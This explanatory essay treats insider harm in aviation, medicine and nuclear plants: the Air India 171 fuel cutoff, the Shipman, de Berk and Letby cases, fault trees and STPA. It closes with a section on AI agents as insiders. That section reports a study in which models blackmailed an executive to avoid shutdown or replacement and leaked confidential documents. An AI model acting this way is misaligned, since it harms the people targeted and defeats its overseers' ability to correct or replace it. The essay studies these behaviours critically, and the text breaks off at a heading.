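Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. In a preliminary report a month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau said that both fuel switches had moved from run to cutoff, one second apart, about three seconds after lift-off. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. The bureau did not identify the speakers. Someone moved the switches back within 10 to 14 seconds and one engine began to recover, but the aircraft was too low to avoid crashing. Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026) takes the exchange as a hint that the cutoff was unintentional. The exchange is weak evidence either way, since a pilot who had cut the fuel deliberately might also deny it, and one pilot could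 have turned the switches off and the other turned them back on.

The main possible mechanical cause was a fault in the lock that stops the switches from moving by accident. In 2018 the FAA warned that some Boeing aircraft had switches with the lock disengaged and advised airlines to inspect them. Air India did not, because the advice was not compulsory. After the crash it checked its Boeing 787s and 737s and found no problems, according to AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (2026). In July 2026 a minister told parliament that investigators had so far found no defect in the locking mechanism of the crashed aircraft, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026).

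If the lock was sound, someone probably moved the switches, though it could have been a slip like the Delta captain's. The Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* claimed that Indian investigators were preparing to call the act "almost certainly" intentional, and that the captain was the main suspect. Hindustan Times' *AI 171 pilot 'intentionally shut fuel switches'* summarises the newspaper's evidence: cleaned-up cockpit audio that reportedly identified who moved the switches, simulator tests that produced no failure that stopped both engines, and the position of the control columns in the last seconds, when only the first officer's was set to climb. The sources were unnamed people in Western aviation agencies, who described weeks of confrontation with the Indian side, so they were not neutral. The Indian bureau has not confirmed the claim, and pilots' associations and the captain's family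 reject it.

The captain's father has asked India's Supreme Court for an independent investigation. The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026) reports that the bureau told the court an "absolute statutory prohibition" prevents it from disclosing the cockpit recording. This secrecy makes sense under rules meant for learning from accidents without assigning blame. If the investigators do blame the captain, it will prevent his family from checking the most important evidence against him.

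According to NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026), the bureau has also carried out a psychological autopsy, in which specialists reconstruct a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews. The specialists usually know what the person is suspected of, so they can mistake money worries or a recent loss for a motive.

In April 1989, an explosion in a gun turret on the US Navy battleship *Iowa* killed 47 sailors. The Navy announced that one of the dead, Clayton Hartwig, had probably caused it on purpose, relying partly on an FBI analysis of his personality that a panel of psychologists later criticised. Sandia National Laboratories then found that ramming the bags of gunpowder too hard into the gun could set them off. A Navy test confirmed this, and the Navy suspended firing of its 16-inch guns. In 1991 it said that it could not establish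 the cause and apologised to Hartwig's family. Blaming him had injured his reputation and meant that crews could go on working with a hazard that nobody was looking for.

On 18 November 2026 the Indian government told the Supreme Court that the Air India investigation was in its final stage (Saxena, 2026, *‘In Final Stage…’, Centre To SC On Probe*). The court adjourned for two weeks. It had earlier expected a draft report in October, and the bureau had still not published a finding on why the switches moved.

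### Harold Shipman and the sequential test

A murder in medicine can pass as an expected death because patients die every day, whereas a plane crash obviously needs explaining. Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, killed patients, mostly elderly women, with injections of diamorphine and signed many of their death certificates himself. A court convicted him of 15 murders in January 2000. A public inquiry concluded in 2002 that he had killed at least 215 people since 1975.

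Another local doctor, Linda Reynolds, told the coroner in March 1998 that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. Police closed their investigation within weeks without discovering that he had a criminal record for forging prescriptions. He then killed three more people, and was caught that summer because he had clumsily forged a patient's will and her daughter, a solicitor, did not believe it was genuine.

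Statisticians later asked whether death records could have exposed him sooner. David Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a method that the mathematician Abraham Wald had devised in the 1940s for inspecting wartime production. An ordinary statistical test allows for one look at the data, so someone who repeats it every month will eventually get a false alarm by chance. Wald's test allows the inspector to look as often as they like.

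It compares two explanations, one in which the doctor's patients die at the expected rate and one in which they die at twice that rate. The expected number comes from patients of the same age and sex elsewhere. Every death is twice as likely under the second explanation, so each one counts towards it. But the second explanation also predicts more deaths as time passes, so time without deaths counts against it. Put together, these give a running total:

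total = 0.69 × deaths that happened − deaths expected

The figure 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The total rises only while deaths run more than about 44 per cent above the expected number. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a set level, which depends on how much risk of a false alarm the inspector will accept.

If a practice has 16 deaths a year when 10 are expected, its total grows by 1.1 a year (0.693 × 16 − 10). If it has the expected 10, its total falls by about 3 a year. The table gives the result for the practice with 16 deaths, with the same limit on missing a doubled death rate as on raising a false alarm.

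| Accepted risk of a false alarm | Total that raises the alarm | Year in which the alarm comes | False alarms among 10,000 honest doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 5th | About 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 9th | About 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 | 13th | Almost certainly none |

A practice with 20 deaths a year would reach even the strictest level in the fourth year.

If applied to Shipman's patients aged over 64, the test would have raised an alarm in the mid-1980s, more than ten years before his arrest and before most of the murders. But the researchers already knew which doctor to examine, and in the 1980s nobody was collecting data on deaths among each doctor's patients in a form that made the test possible.

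The alarm also cannot show why patients died. When researchers tried the method on other family doctors, they quickly found one with a higher death rate than Shipman's. According to Spiegelhalter's *The Art of Statistics* (2019), this doctor worked in a seaside town full of retirement homes and took care to let his patients die at home rather than in hospital. Even the strictest threshold could not have protected him, because his total exceeded the expected figure because that figure did not fit his practice, not by chance. Someone would have had to check his patients' notes discreetly, since a newspaper story comparing him with Shipman would have ruined him.

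### Lucia de Berk

Dutch courts made the opposite error with Lucia de Berk, a nurse at a children's hospital in The Hague. After a baby died there unexpectedly in September 2001, colleagues remarked that she had been present at many deaths and resuscitations. Investigators then searched the records for more such incidents. In 2003 a court convicted her of four murders and three attempted murders, and in 2004 an appeal court raised this to seven murders and three attempts.

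At the first trial, an expert told the court that the chance of the nurse being present at so many incidents by coincidence was 1 in 342 million. He began with one ward, where she had worked 142 of 1,029 shifts and all eight incidents had happened during hers. If incidents fall on shifts at random, the chance of that is about 1 in 9 million. He multiplied this by 27, the number of nurses, because any of them might have had such bad luck, which gave about 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied the result by the figures for two wards in another hospital where she had worked, 1 in 14 and 1 in 73.

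The last step, multiplying the figures, was wrong because it makes anyone look suspicious if they work in enough places. A nurse who worked on 20 wards, with a record on each that half of all nurses would match, would get a combined figure of about 1 in a million. The figure of 1 in 73 for one of the two extra wards arose because de Berk had worked a single shift there and one of five incidents happened during it.

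The eight incidents were a bigger problem. Staff picked them out when they already suspected her, and were more likely to count an event as suspicious if she had been on duty. The ward had slightly more deaths in the three years before she worked there than in the three years she did. The expert also assumed that all nurses were equally likely to meet an emergency, though some work more nights or care for sicker children. Richard Gill and other statisticians corrected for some of these points and got a chance of a few per cent that a nurse would have such a record by coincidence. Thousands of innocent nurses would have a record that unlikely, and murderous nurses are extremely rare, so most nurses flagged this way would be innocent, as with the polygraph.

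The appeal court said it did not rely on the calculation. It treated two deaths as proven poisonings and then required less evidence for the others, so the same list of incidents still counted against her. It also read a diary entry about giving in to a "compulsion" as a reference to killing, though she said it meant reading tarot cards for patients. Experts later concluded that the baby whose death had started the case had probably died naturally. The Supreme Court reopened the case in 2008, and a court acquitted her in April 2010. She had spent more than six years in prison, where she had a stroke.

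### Lucy Letby

People now disagree about the case of Lucy Letby, a nurse on the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital in England. In August 2023 a jury convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder six others in 2015 and 2016, and a second jury later convicted her of another attempted murder. She is serving 15 whole-life sentences. The Court of Appeal has refused her permission to appeal, and she still says she is innocent.

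The prosecution combined several kinds of evidence. Senior doctors had repeatedly linked Letby to sudden, unexplained collapses. Medical experts told the jury that somebody had injected air or insulin. Blood tests on two babies had found a lot of insulin but little C-peptide, a substance the body releases along with its own insulin. A chart placed her on duty at every suspicious event. Police had also found notes in her handwriting, one of which read "I AM EVIL I DID THIS". Her supporters answer that other notes claimed innocence, and that a distressed person who knew she was under suspicion might write such things. Hughes's *What if Lucy Letby is innocent?* gives both readings, and it is hard to tell which is right, as it was with de Berk's diary.

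Fourteen international specialists re-examined the medical records and reported in 2025 that they had found no evidence of murder. They attributed the deaths and collapses to natural causes or poor care. No court has tested their conclusions under cross-examination. Chris Fitzpatrick, a retired obstetrician who believes Letby is innocent, notes in The Irish Times' *What if Lucy Letby never killed a baby?* (2026) that her original defence called no medical experts. Statisticians object that the chart left out other deaths on the unit, which is the mistake investigators made with de Berk. But the prosecution gave the jury no probability, and it had medical evidence that did not depend on the chart.

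Lucy Letby's lawyers have applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the Court of Appeal if it sees a "real possibility" that the convictions would not stand. They raised a further point in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns*. A hospital had reportedly stopped the prosecution's insulin expert from treating children during the trial because of safety concerns, and nobody told the defence. A tribunal had declined to suspend him and ordered supervision instead. Prosecutors say they did not know. The commission has not announced a decision, and the convictions stand unless a court overturns them.

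Lady Justice Thirlwall's public inquiry published its findings on 15 September 2026. It took the convictions as its starting point and expressed no view of its own on guilt (The Irish Times, *Lucy Letby report*, 2026). The inquiry found that managers had been worried about the hospital's reputation and did not contact the police until May 2017, long after the doctors raised their concerns. Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, a summary for health managers, quotes the inquiry's warning that the health service "cannot operate on the basis that harm is unthinkable". The hospital's board did not routinely receive information about deaths on the unit.

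Some of these criticisms hold whether or not Letby is guilty. Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report* lists among its findings that the rise in deaths was a reason to investigate much earlier. If the panel is right, an early investigation would have found a badly run unit, and that could also have saved babies. Deaths on the unit fell after managers moved Letby to other work in July 2016, but The Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report* records that the hospital also downgraded the unit that month, after which it took less fragile babies. Either change could explain the fall.

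### How sure to be before acting

Managers at Chester had to decide what to do while they were still unsure, and so does anyone who receives such a report. It helps to compare the two possible mistakes. If acting against an innocent person does harm *A*, and failing to act against a guilty one does harm *B*, acting is the better choice when the chance of guilt, *p*, satisfies

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*).

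If leaving a killer on a ward is 100 times worse than wrongly moving an honest nurse to office work, then moving a nurse is right whenever the chance of guilt is above about 1 per cent. If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, a court needs to be more than 90 per cent sure before it convicts. These ratios are invented, but they show why a manager can be right to move somebody on evidence far too weak for a conviction.

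The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Recommendations* follow the same reasoning. By the end of March 2027, the health service in England should have a one-page protocol for suspicions of deliberate harm. Managers would have to act at once on any suspicion raised in good faith, even if they don't believe it or the person raising it is unsure. They could do nothing only if the concern was obviously irrational or malicious, and they would have to record that judgement. The first step would probably be to move the suspected person away from patients during the investigation.

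The rule would have helped with Shipman, though a family doctor who runs his own practice is harder to move than a nurse. But with a threshold of 1 per cent, as many as 99 out of 100 people it moves may be innocent. The calculation works only if the move does them little harm, and colleagues who learn that a nurse has left the ward on suspicion of killing children are unlikely to treat it as routine. They may also remember her presence at other deaths, as de Berk's colleagues did, and the resulting list of incidents is no longer independent evidence. Someone who does not know whom the others suspect should therefore choose which deaths to review.

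Fitzpatrick objects that if doctors consider murder after every unexpected death, parents will suspect the staff and staff will have to defend themselves. He has a point, because sudden deaths among very premature babies are far more common than murders. Reviewing every unexpected death in the same way, before anyone is under suspicion, would avoid singling people out and also find poor care.

Waiting also does harm, even when the person responsible is dead. If a pilot deliberately crashed the China Eastern flight, airlines have gone more than four years without an official account of whether he had been ill, whether colleagues had noticed anything or if he was alone in the cockpit. Investigators could publish what the recorders captured before they decide on a motive, as the Indian bureau partly did within a month.

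Better records would make it easier to establish either intended harm or an accident. The inquiry wants cameras on cots and digital locks that record who opens the insulin store. Fitzpatrick thinks good staffing would protect babies better than cameras, but he also believes Letby would be free today if cameras had been in place.

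## Analysing a system when a member may intend harm

Engineers who design plants and aircraft try to list beforehand the ways a system could fail and estimate how likely each one is. They often model a person as a component with a failure rate, much like a valve. An operator might, for instance, skip a step once in every 1,000 attempts. This works reasonably well for mistakes, because people do not aim their mistakes at the places engineers forgot to protect. But someone who intends harm looks for those places and chooses when to act.

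### Failure rates and choices

Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, and either one can cool it alone. Each pump fails to start once in every 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million times (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). If the plant needs the pumps in an emergency once every ten years, it can expect to lose both about once in 10 million years.

Engineers know that two pumps may not fail independently even when everyone is honest. For example, one mechanic may fit the wrong seal to both. If each pump fails once in 1,000 times and 5 per cent of those failures have a shared cause like this, both pumps fail together about once in 20,000 times, 50 times as often as if their failures were independent.

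For an insider who can reach both pumps, the risk is the chance that the person acts multiplied by the chance of success. Suppose 20 people have access to both pumps, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attempting sabotage in any year, and half of all attempts succeed. The yearly risk is

20 × 1/100,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 10,000.

This calculation does not include the reliability of the pumps. It also does not include the rarity of emergencies, because an insider can cause an emergency or wait for one. Adding pumps therefore affects the two risks very differently.

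| Number of pumps | All fail at random | An insider with access to all of them disables them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 2 | Once in 10 million years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 3 | Once in 10 billion years | Once in 10,000 years |

Disabling a third pump would take a saboteur a little longer, so the right-hand column is slightly too pessimistic. Dividing access so that nobody may enter both pump rooms helps much more, because a saboteur then needs an accomplice or a way through a locked door. If that cuts the saboteur's chance of success from 50 per cent to 2 per cent, the risk falls to 1 in 250,000 a year.

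These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that an employee will attempt sabotage. An engineer can compare designs without one. Dividing the access cuts the plant's risk from insiders by a factor of 25 whether the chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, as long as the change does not affect how many people try.

A saboteur's ability to choose where to act also changes the value of an inspection. Suppose an inspector has time to check one of two pump rooms each night and finds 90 per cent of the faults in it. If faults are equally common in both rooms, she finds on average 45 per cent of them on the first night, whether she always checks the same room or tosses a coin, so an analysis based only on failure rates gives no reason to prefer the coin. But a saboteur who knows that she always checks the same room will use the other one, and she will find none of his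 work. If she tosses a coin, she still has a 45 per cent chance of finding it.

### Using safety models to find what a saboteur would need

Nuclear engineers have detailed models of how a reactor can fail. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and traces it back through "and" and "or" branches to the separate failures that could cause it. Varnado and Ortiz (1979), in *Fault Tree Analysis for Vital Area Identification*, described how to use these diagrams to decide which parts of a nuclear site to protect from saboteurs. Under an earlier official guideline, power plants were supposed to treat almost all safety equipment as vital, but reviewers applied it unevenly. By the early 1980s analysts had used fault trees to study every nuclear power plant in the United States.

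Varnado and Whitehead (2008), in *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees*, give a later version of the procedure. Analysts keep the logic of the plant's safety model but discard its probabilities. They put back failures that safety engineers had left out as too unlikely, such as a burst tank, because somebody with explosives can cause them. They take out random breakdowns and operators' mistakes, since they need not assume that these coincide with an attack. They count on operators to rescue the plant only if strict conditions are met, including enough time, practised procedures and no interference from the attackers. They then replace each harmful act with the places from which a person could carry it out.

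In the two-pump example, suppose a saboteur can disable the first pump from room A and the second from room B, and the control cables for both pumps run through room C. The reactor loses its cooling if the saboteur reaches

(A or C) and (B or C), which simplifies to C or (A and B).

Analysts call each combination that is enough to cause the accident a target set. Here the target sets are room C alone, and rooms A and B together. The plant must protect at least one room in every target set, so it must protect C and either A or B. It can leave the other pump room outside the vital areas. Computer programs do this analysis for the much larger diagrams of real plants. Shared rooms like C are a common problem. In one of Varnado and Whitehead's illustrations, a saboteur can cut the control power to an emergency generator from any of four rooms, including the reactor control room.

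Analysts consider who the attackers might be only at this stage. Regulators define a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, equipment and skills. Analysts remove from the fault tree any act that these attackers could not carry out. They assume that acts the plant cannot prevent, such as cutting the power lines outside its fence, have already happened. Because they complete the tree before considering the threat, they can reuse the tree when the government revises the definition. But the plant has no duty to prepare for the acts they remove. If officials assume a single insider, for example, analysts will remove any act that needs two people at once.

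Varnado and Whitehead mention insiders only in passing. A lock on room C does not keep out the electricians who work there. Analysts can extend the method by comparing the target sets with the list of people who may enter each room. Anyone with access to room C, or to both A and B, could cause the accident alone. Managers can then withdraw access to one of the pump rooms, or require a second person in room C, without judging the employees themselves.

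The method also assumes that no vital equipment is out for maintenance during an attack, which an insider can exploit because he can read the maintenance schedule. The guidance deals with maintenance separately, and may require a plant to guard its backup equipment while a vital pump is out of service. The method covers only acts that could expose people to radiation, so it would give little weight to an ordinary steam turbine like the one damaged at Doel.

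Vital area identification has other limits. According to Cohn, Sandt and colleagues, in *A Dynamic, Integrated Approach to Vital Area Identification*, it assumes that core damage follows almost at once when someone sabotages a vital area, and ignores what happens in between. Sandt, Williams and Aldemir, in *Technique for Managing STPA Results in Physical Security Applications*, point out that it also relies on finished safety studies, which may not exist for new reactor designs. They turn instead to a method that engineers can use early in the design process.

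### Leveson's method

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines are supposed to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident happens when they fail. An accident can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. On the Germanwings flight, the autopilot descended towards the altitude the co-pilot had selected, and the cockpit door resisted blows. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), Leveson argues that neither safety nor security is the same as reliability.

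Her technique is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, and then draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop a controller, which may be a person, a computer or a government office, gives commands and receives feedback. The controller acts on a picture of the current situation, which Leveson calls a process model. For each command, the analysts ask whether it could be dangerous to:

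- give it;
- withhold it;
- give it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or
- stop it too soon or continue it too long.

They then look for reasons why the controller might do any of these things.

People usually take unsafe actions because they misunderstand what the system is doing. The training slides *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) give the example of a pilot who raises the aircraft's nose when it is already flying slowly. He believes the automatic throttle will add power, but it will not, and nothing in the cockpit makes this clear. The analysis leads to better instruments, whereas a simpler inquiry might have recorded only pilot error.

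*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extends the approach to deliberate attacks. It shifts the focus from the attacker to the weaknesses in the system that an attacker exploits. Analysts follow the same steps as in the original approach and add deliberate causes only in the last step, when they look for reasons behind a dangerous command.

This works well when an outsider deceives an honest controller. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. A broken sensor could have misled the operators in much the same way, so an analyst who had planned for one would already have done part of the work. *SAFE and Secure* describes a related method for software-driven systems. It classifies errors by their immediate effect on a component and treats the cause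 separately, so faults and attacks can go on the same list.

### One altitude selection

The Germanwings co-pilot began the fatal descent with a single command. The BEA found that the selected altitude changed from 38,000 feet to 100 feet within one second. All four of Leveson's questions apply to selecting an altitude. It is dangerous to select an altitude below the mountains ahead, or to fail to select a lower one when the cabin loses pressure. A pilot can also descend before the aircraft below has moved away, or continue below the altitude the controller has approved.

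An analyst would then ask why a pilot might choose an altitude that is far too low.

| Reason | The pilot's picture of the situation | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot turns the dial too far | Wrong about what he has selected | A clearer display, or a check by the other pilot |
| The pilot mishears the controller | Wrong about what the controller approved | Repeating the instruction back |
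| The pilot has lost track of the aircraft's position | Wrong about the ground below | A map display or a terrain warning |
| The pilot wants to crash | Right | Something that blocks the command or lets another person reverse it |

The first three remedies give the pilot better information, which won't stop a pilot who wants to crash. The Germanwings co-pilot received accurate information during the descent. Controllers called him, people knocked on the door, and about 25 seconds before the impact an automatic voice began warning him of the terrain and telling him to pull up. He had also raised the selected speed in steps to 350 knots, the highest setting available, which suggests that he was following the aircraft's progress. His illness may have distorted his judgement of his own life, but there is no sign that he misunderstood where the aircraft was going.

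The method works better when applied to the organisations that supervised the pilot. His employer and the German aviation authority were also controllers, since they could stop him from flying, and they had a wrong picture of his health because he withheld the sick notes and did not declare his illness. A malicious insider can understand the situation fully while giving false feedback to everyone who supervises him. An analyst who had drawn the control loop between the pilot and the authority would have seen, without suspecting this particular pilot, that most of the feedback came from the pilot himself.

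Engineers could also make the autopilot reject any altitude below the surrounding terrain. This would block both accidental and deliberate selections. But a pilot who intended to crash could still switch off the autopilot and push the nose down by hand. If engineers extended the limit to manual flying, an honest pilot could no longer override it when the terrain map was wrong.

### Does intent matter to the analysis?

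Supporters of Leveson's approach argue, with good reason, that analysts can prevent losses without knowing whether the cause is malice or accident. Investigators often cannot establish intent even after a loss, as in the SilkAir crash. A plant probably has far fewer weaknesses than possible attackers, so a list of weaknesses is easier to complete. Fixing a weakness also protects against people nobody has thought of, including insiders. The security version of the method does consider intent, at its last step.

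The claim holds best for limits on what any one person can do. Two launch keys too far apart for one officer to turn, separate access to two pumps, and a coded lock on a warhead work the same way against a careless person and a hostile one, because they do not depend on that person's honesty. In five of the six known cases in which an airline pilot deliberately crashed an airliner, the other pilot had left him alone in the cockpit. A rule against leaving one person in the cockpit removes that opportunity, whatever the pilot's reasons. In the sixth, in 1982, the captain of a Japan Airlines flight forced the nose down as it approached Tokyo. The co-pilot and flight engineer fought him for control, and most of the people on board survived.

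Intent matters much more for monitoring. A sensor that checks a pump every Monday will find a worn bearing sooner or later, but a saboteur can act on a Tuesday and finish before the next check. Self-reporting is even weaker, because the insider writes the report. Procedures help honest staff do the right thing in the right order, but a saboteur can also use them to learn which steps matter and when colleagues will be busy elsewhere.

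Even the limits need to be re-examined, because engineers who design a limit against mistakes often include an override for emergencies. Honest staff seldom use the override, but a malicious insider will look for it first. Intent therefore changes little in the first steps of the analysis, where analysts list the losses and the dangerous commands, but it strongly affects whether a given safeguard will work.

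Leveson's method also gives no probabilities. This avoids the false precision of the pump calculation, but it leaves managers with a long list of weaknesses and no obvious way to decide which to fix first. Sandt and colleagues propose a technique for managing such results at nuclear sites. STPA's developers report that in safety work it finds everything fault trees find, along with many dangers that arise without anything breaking. There is much less evidence for its use in security, particularly against insiders.

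### Analyses of pilots who crash deliberately

*The System Theoretic Accident Modelling and Process (STAMP) of medical pilot knock-out events* (Schmid, Vollrath and Stanton, 2018) applies Leveson's method to the Germanwings crash and compares pilots who fall ill in flight with pilots who crash on purpose. It concludes that airlines already handle sudden illness very well through existing rules and procedures. Protection against a deliberate crash relied mainly on medical decisions before the flight and on support programmes for pilots. Those safeguards need the pilot's cooperation, so the conclusion fits the weakness in the table above.

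Schmid and Stanton (2019), in *A future airliner's reduced-crew*, went on to consider an airliner with one pilot on board and another on the ground. In their design, automatic systems monitor the onboard pilot's health and commands and raise two levels of alert. At the lower level, the ground pilot starts to help. At the higher level, the aircraft ignores all commands from the cockpit and control passes to the ground.

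They then replayed the Germanwings events in this design. The co-pilot's brief selections of 100 feet on the outbound flight would have raised the lower alert. In their model, the co-pilot then reports that everything is under control, and the ground pilot asks nothing more. The monitoring fails here because it relies on the co-pilot's own explanation. The airline might record the event or send him to a support programme, but would probably not take him off duty. On the return flight, the descent from cruising height would have raised the higher alert. With the co-pilot's commands limited, the ground pilot would have landed the aircraft.

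The result depends on the quality of the alerts. An airline pilot who reviewed the study said that even a human pilot would find it hard to interpret someone selecting an altitude of 100 feet while flying at 38,000 feet. If the alert threshold is too low, the system will take control away from honest pilots who have made a slip. Schmid and Stanton acknowledge that nobody has tested their predictions in a simulator. Their scenarios also always place the malicious person on board. Their ground pilot helps four to six aircraft one after another during take-offs and landings, and can take control of an aircraft in an emergency. A malicious ground pilot might therefore reach more aircraft than any co-pilot can, and a full analysis would have to include that control loop.

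### When safety and security conflict

Each lock on a pump room also slows an operator who needs to reach the pump. Dividing the access in the pump example reduced the insider risk from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 250,000. Suppose the extra locks delay operators so much that one emergency in 1,000 turns into an accident. With an emergency every ten years, that adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, slightly more than the risk the locks removed. A plant can measure the delay by running drills but can only guess at the insider risk, so it will usually have better evidence of the locks' harm than of their benefit.

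Varnado and Whitehead describe several conflicts between safety and security. A plant could open its vital areas automatically in an emergency, but a saboteur who started the emergency could then walk into the rest of them. Fewer doors make an area easier to guard but harder to escape from. Guards who shoot inside a plant may hit a steam pipe or disable the equipment they are protecting.

Engineers can sometimes remove a conflict through design, and this is easier before the plant is built. A door with a crash bar opens freely from the inside and stays locked from the outside. In the pump example, only one of the two pump rooms needs protection, so engineers can choose the one that operators need less often in an emergency. Schmid and colleagues list the cockpit door among the conflicts that remain, along with the balance between public safety and pilots' medical privacy.

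A security measure can also cause an accident. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan recounts an incident during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A sentry at a military centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was connected to other bases in the region, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin somebody had wired it wrongly, so it sounded the order for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

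### High-reliability theory and its critics

Sagan used incidents like this one to challenge high-reliability theory, the body of work by Roberts, La Porte, Rochlin and Weick. The classic statement of the opposing view is the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which argues that in systems with many hidden connections, where trouble spreads quickly, some accidents are inevitable however hard people try. Sagan found many near-disasters behind the apparently excellent safety record of American nuclear weapons. He also found that people had often hidden or explained away their failures, so the organisation learned less from them than it should have.

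Defenders of high-reliability theory replied that they had asked how some organisations have so few accidents, and had never claimed that accidents were impossible. The two sides argued mostly about accidents, but they differ more sharply over members who do not share the organisation's aims.

High-reliability theory assumes good faith, as do related theories of how people work with machines. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein et al., 2004) describes joint work as depending on a "basic compact", a usually unspoken agreement to cooperate and to warn the others when one can no longer do so. A malicious member breaks the agreement while appearing to keep it, and the theory is of little use once that happens.

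Perrow and Sagan assume that members and managers have interests of their own, so their account allows for self-interested insiders, such as the missile officers at Malmstrom who shared exam answers and the guards who cheated on security tests. Perrow and Sagan have the stronger argument here, because anyone who relied on official test results at either place would have overestimated its reliability. Sagan later extended his scepticism to insiders who mean harm, arguing that extra guards can make a site less secure.

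High-reliability theory is still useful here. Many insiders succeeded because of ordinary sloppiness at their workplaces, such as the unlocked door that David Learned Dale used in North Carolina or the missing background check at Koeberg. An organisation whose members notice small faults and fix them quickly would have left those insiders fewer openings. But Smirnov's colleagues knew and trusted him when he stole uranium, and closer teamwork might only have made them trust him more.

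Researchers could test whether safety culture affects insider incidents by comparing sites with strong and weak safety cultures. They would need security incident records from many operators, who rarely share them. A long accident-free record is not enough evidence, because a site may have stopped its saboteurs or never had any.

In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow proposed a remedy that does not depend on who is right about culture. He wanted dangerous material kept in smaller concentrations, so that there is less to release whether the cause is a storm, a mistake or an attack. Some research reactors have switched from weapons-usable uranium to fuel that cannot be used in a bomb, so their managers no longer have to work out which employee might steal enough to make one.

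## Evidence that AI systems act against the organisations that use them

An AI system that reads a company's email and sends messages on its behalf is an insider too. Since 2025, researchers have used simulations to study whether such a system would act against the company. In July 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into the computers of real organisations during tests.

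### Anthropic's insider-threat study

*Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, described language models as possible insider threats. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 and found that the problem was not limited to its own models, according to Willison's blog post about the study, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*. Each model worked as an agent in a simulated company, where it could take actions such as sending emails by itself.

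In the best-known scenario, the researchers gave the model a goal, such as promoting American industry. The model then learned from the company's emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. In some versions the model was to be replaced by a newer one, in others the company had changed direction and no longer wanted what the model had been told to pursue, and in others both were true.

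In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the executive's affair in 96 per cent of runs. The rate was 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In another scenario, some models leaked confidential documents to a rival company that shared their goal. A threat of replacement or a conflict with the company's goals was enough on its own to make some models cause harm, and with neither they almost never did. Direct instructions, such as an order not to use personal affairs as leverage, made harmful actions less common but did not stop them.

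TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) presented Anthropic's results as a warning to companies planning to use AI agents. Anthropic said it had seen no sign of agentic misalignment in real use.

Later models do much better. Anthropic reported in 2026 that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in the test. These models may be safer, but the result could also be due to training on similar situations or to the models recognising the test.

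### Contrived scenarios

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers were fond of their animals and reported the most impressive moments. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, see similar risks in scheming research and criticise its reliance on anecdotes, its lack of control conditions and its use of words that imply human motives.

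Critics object that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The scenario shows that models can produce blackmail, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work. Its threatening storyline may also make a simple conflict between instructions look more serious than it is. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another was better, might switch between them, and nobody would consider that dangerous.

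Summerfield and colleagues also question whether a model has motives of its own, since a prompt can make it play many different characters. Harmful behaviour in one of these roles does not show that the model itself has harmful motives.

Anthropic's study compared runs with and without each pressure, so the pressures probably caused the behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model capable of harm but fully compliant is less worrying, because people can tell it what to do. But direct prohibitions did not stop all the harm in Anthropic's simulation.

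The comparison with an actor is also less reassuring when a model is used for real work. A company that uses a model describes its role in a prompt, much as the researchers did, and blackmail harms the victim even if the model is playing a part. We don't yet know how often real work would put a model under such pressure with no acceptable way out, and a test set in an invented company can't show this.

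### Models that recognise a test

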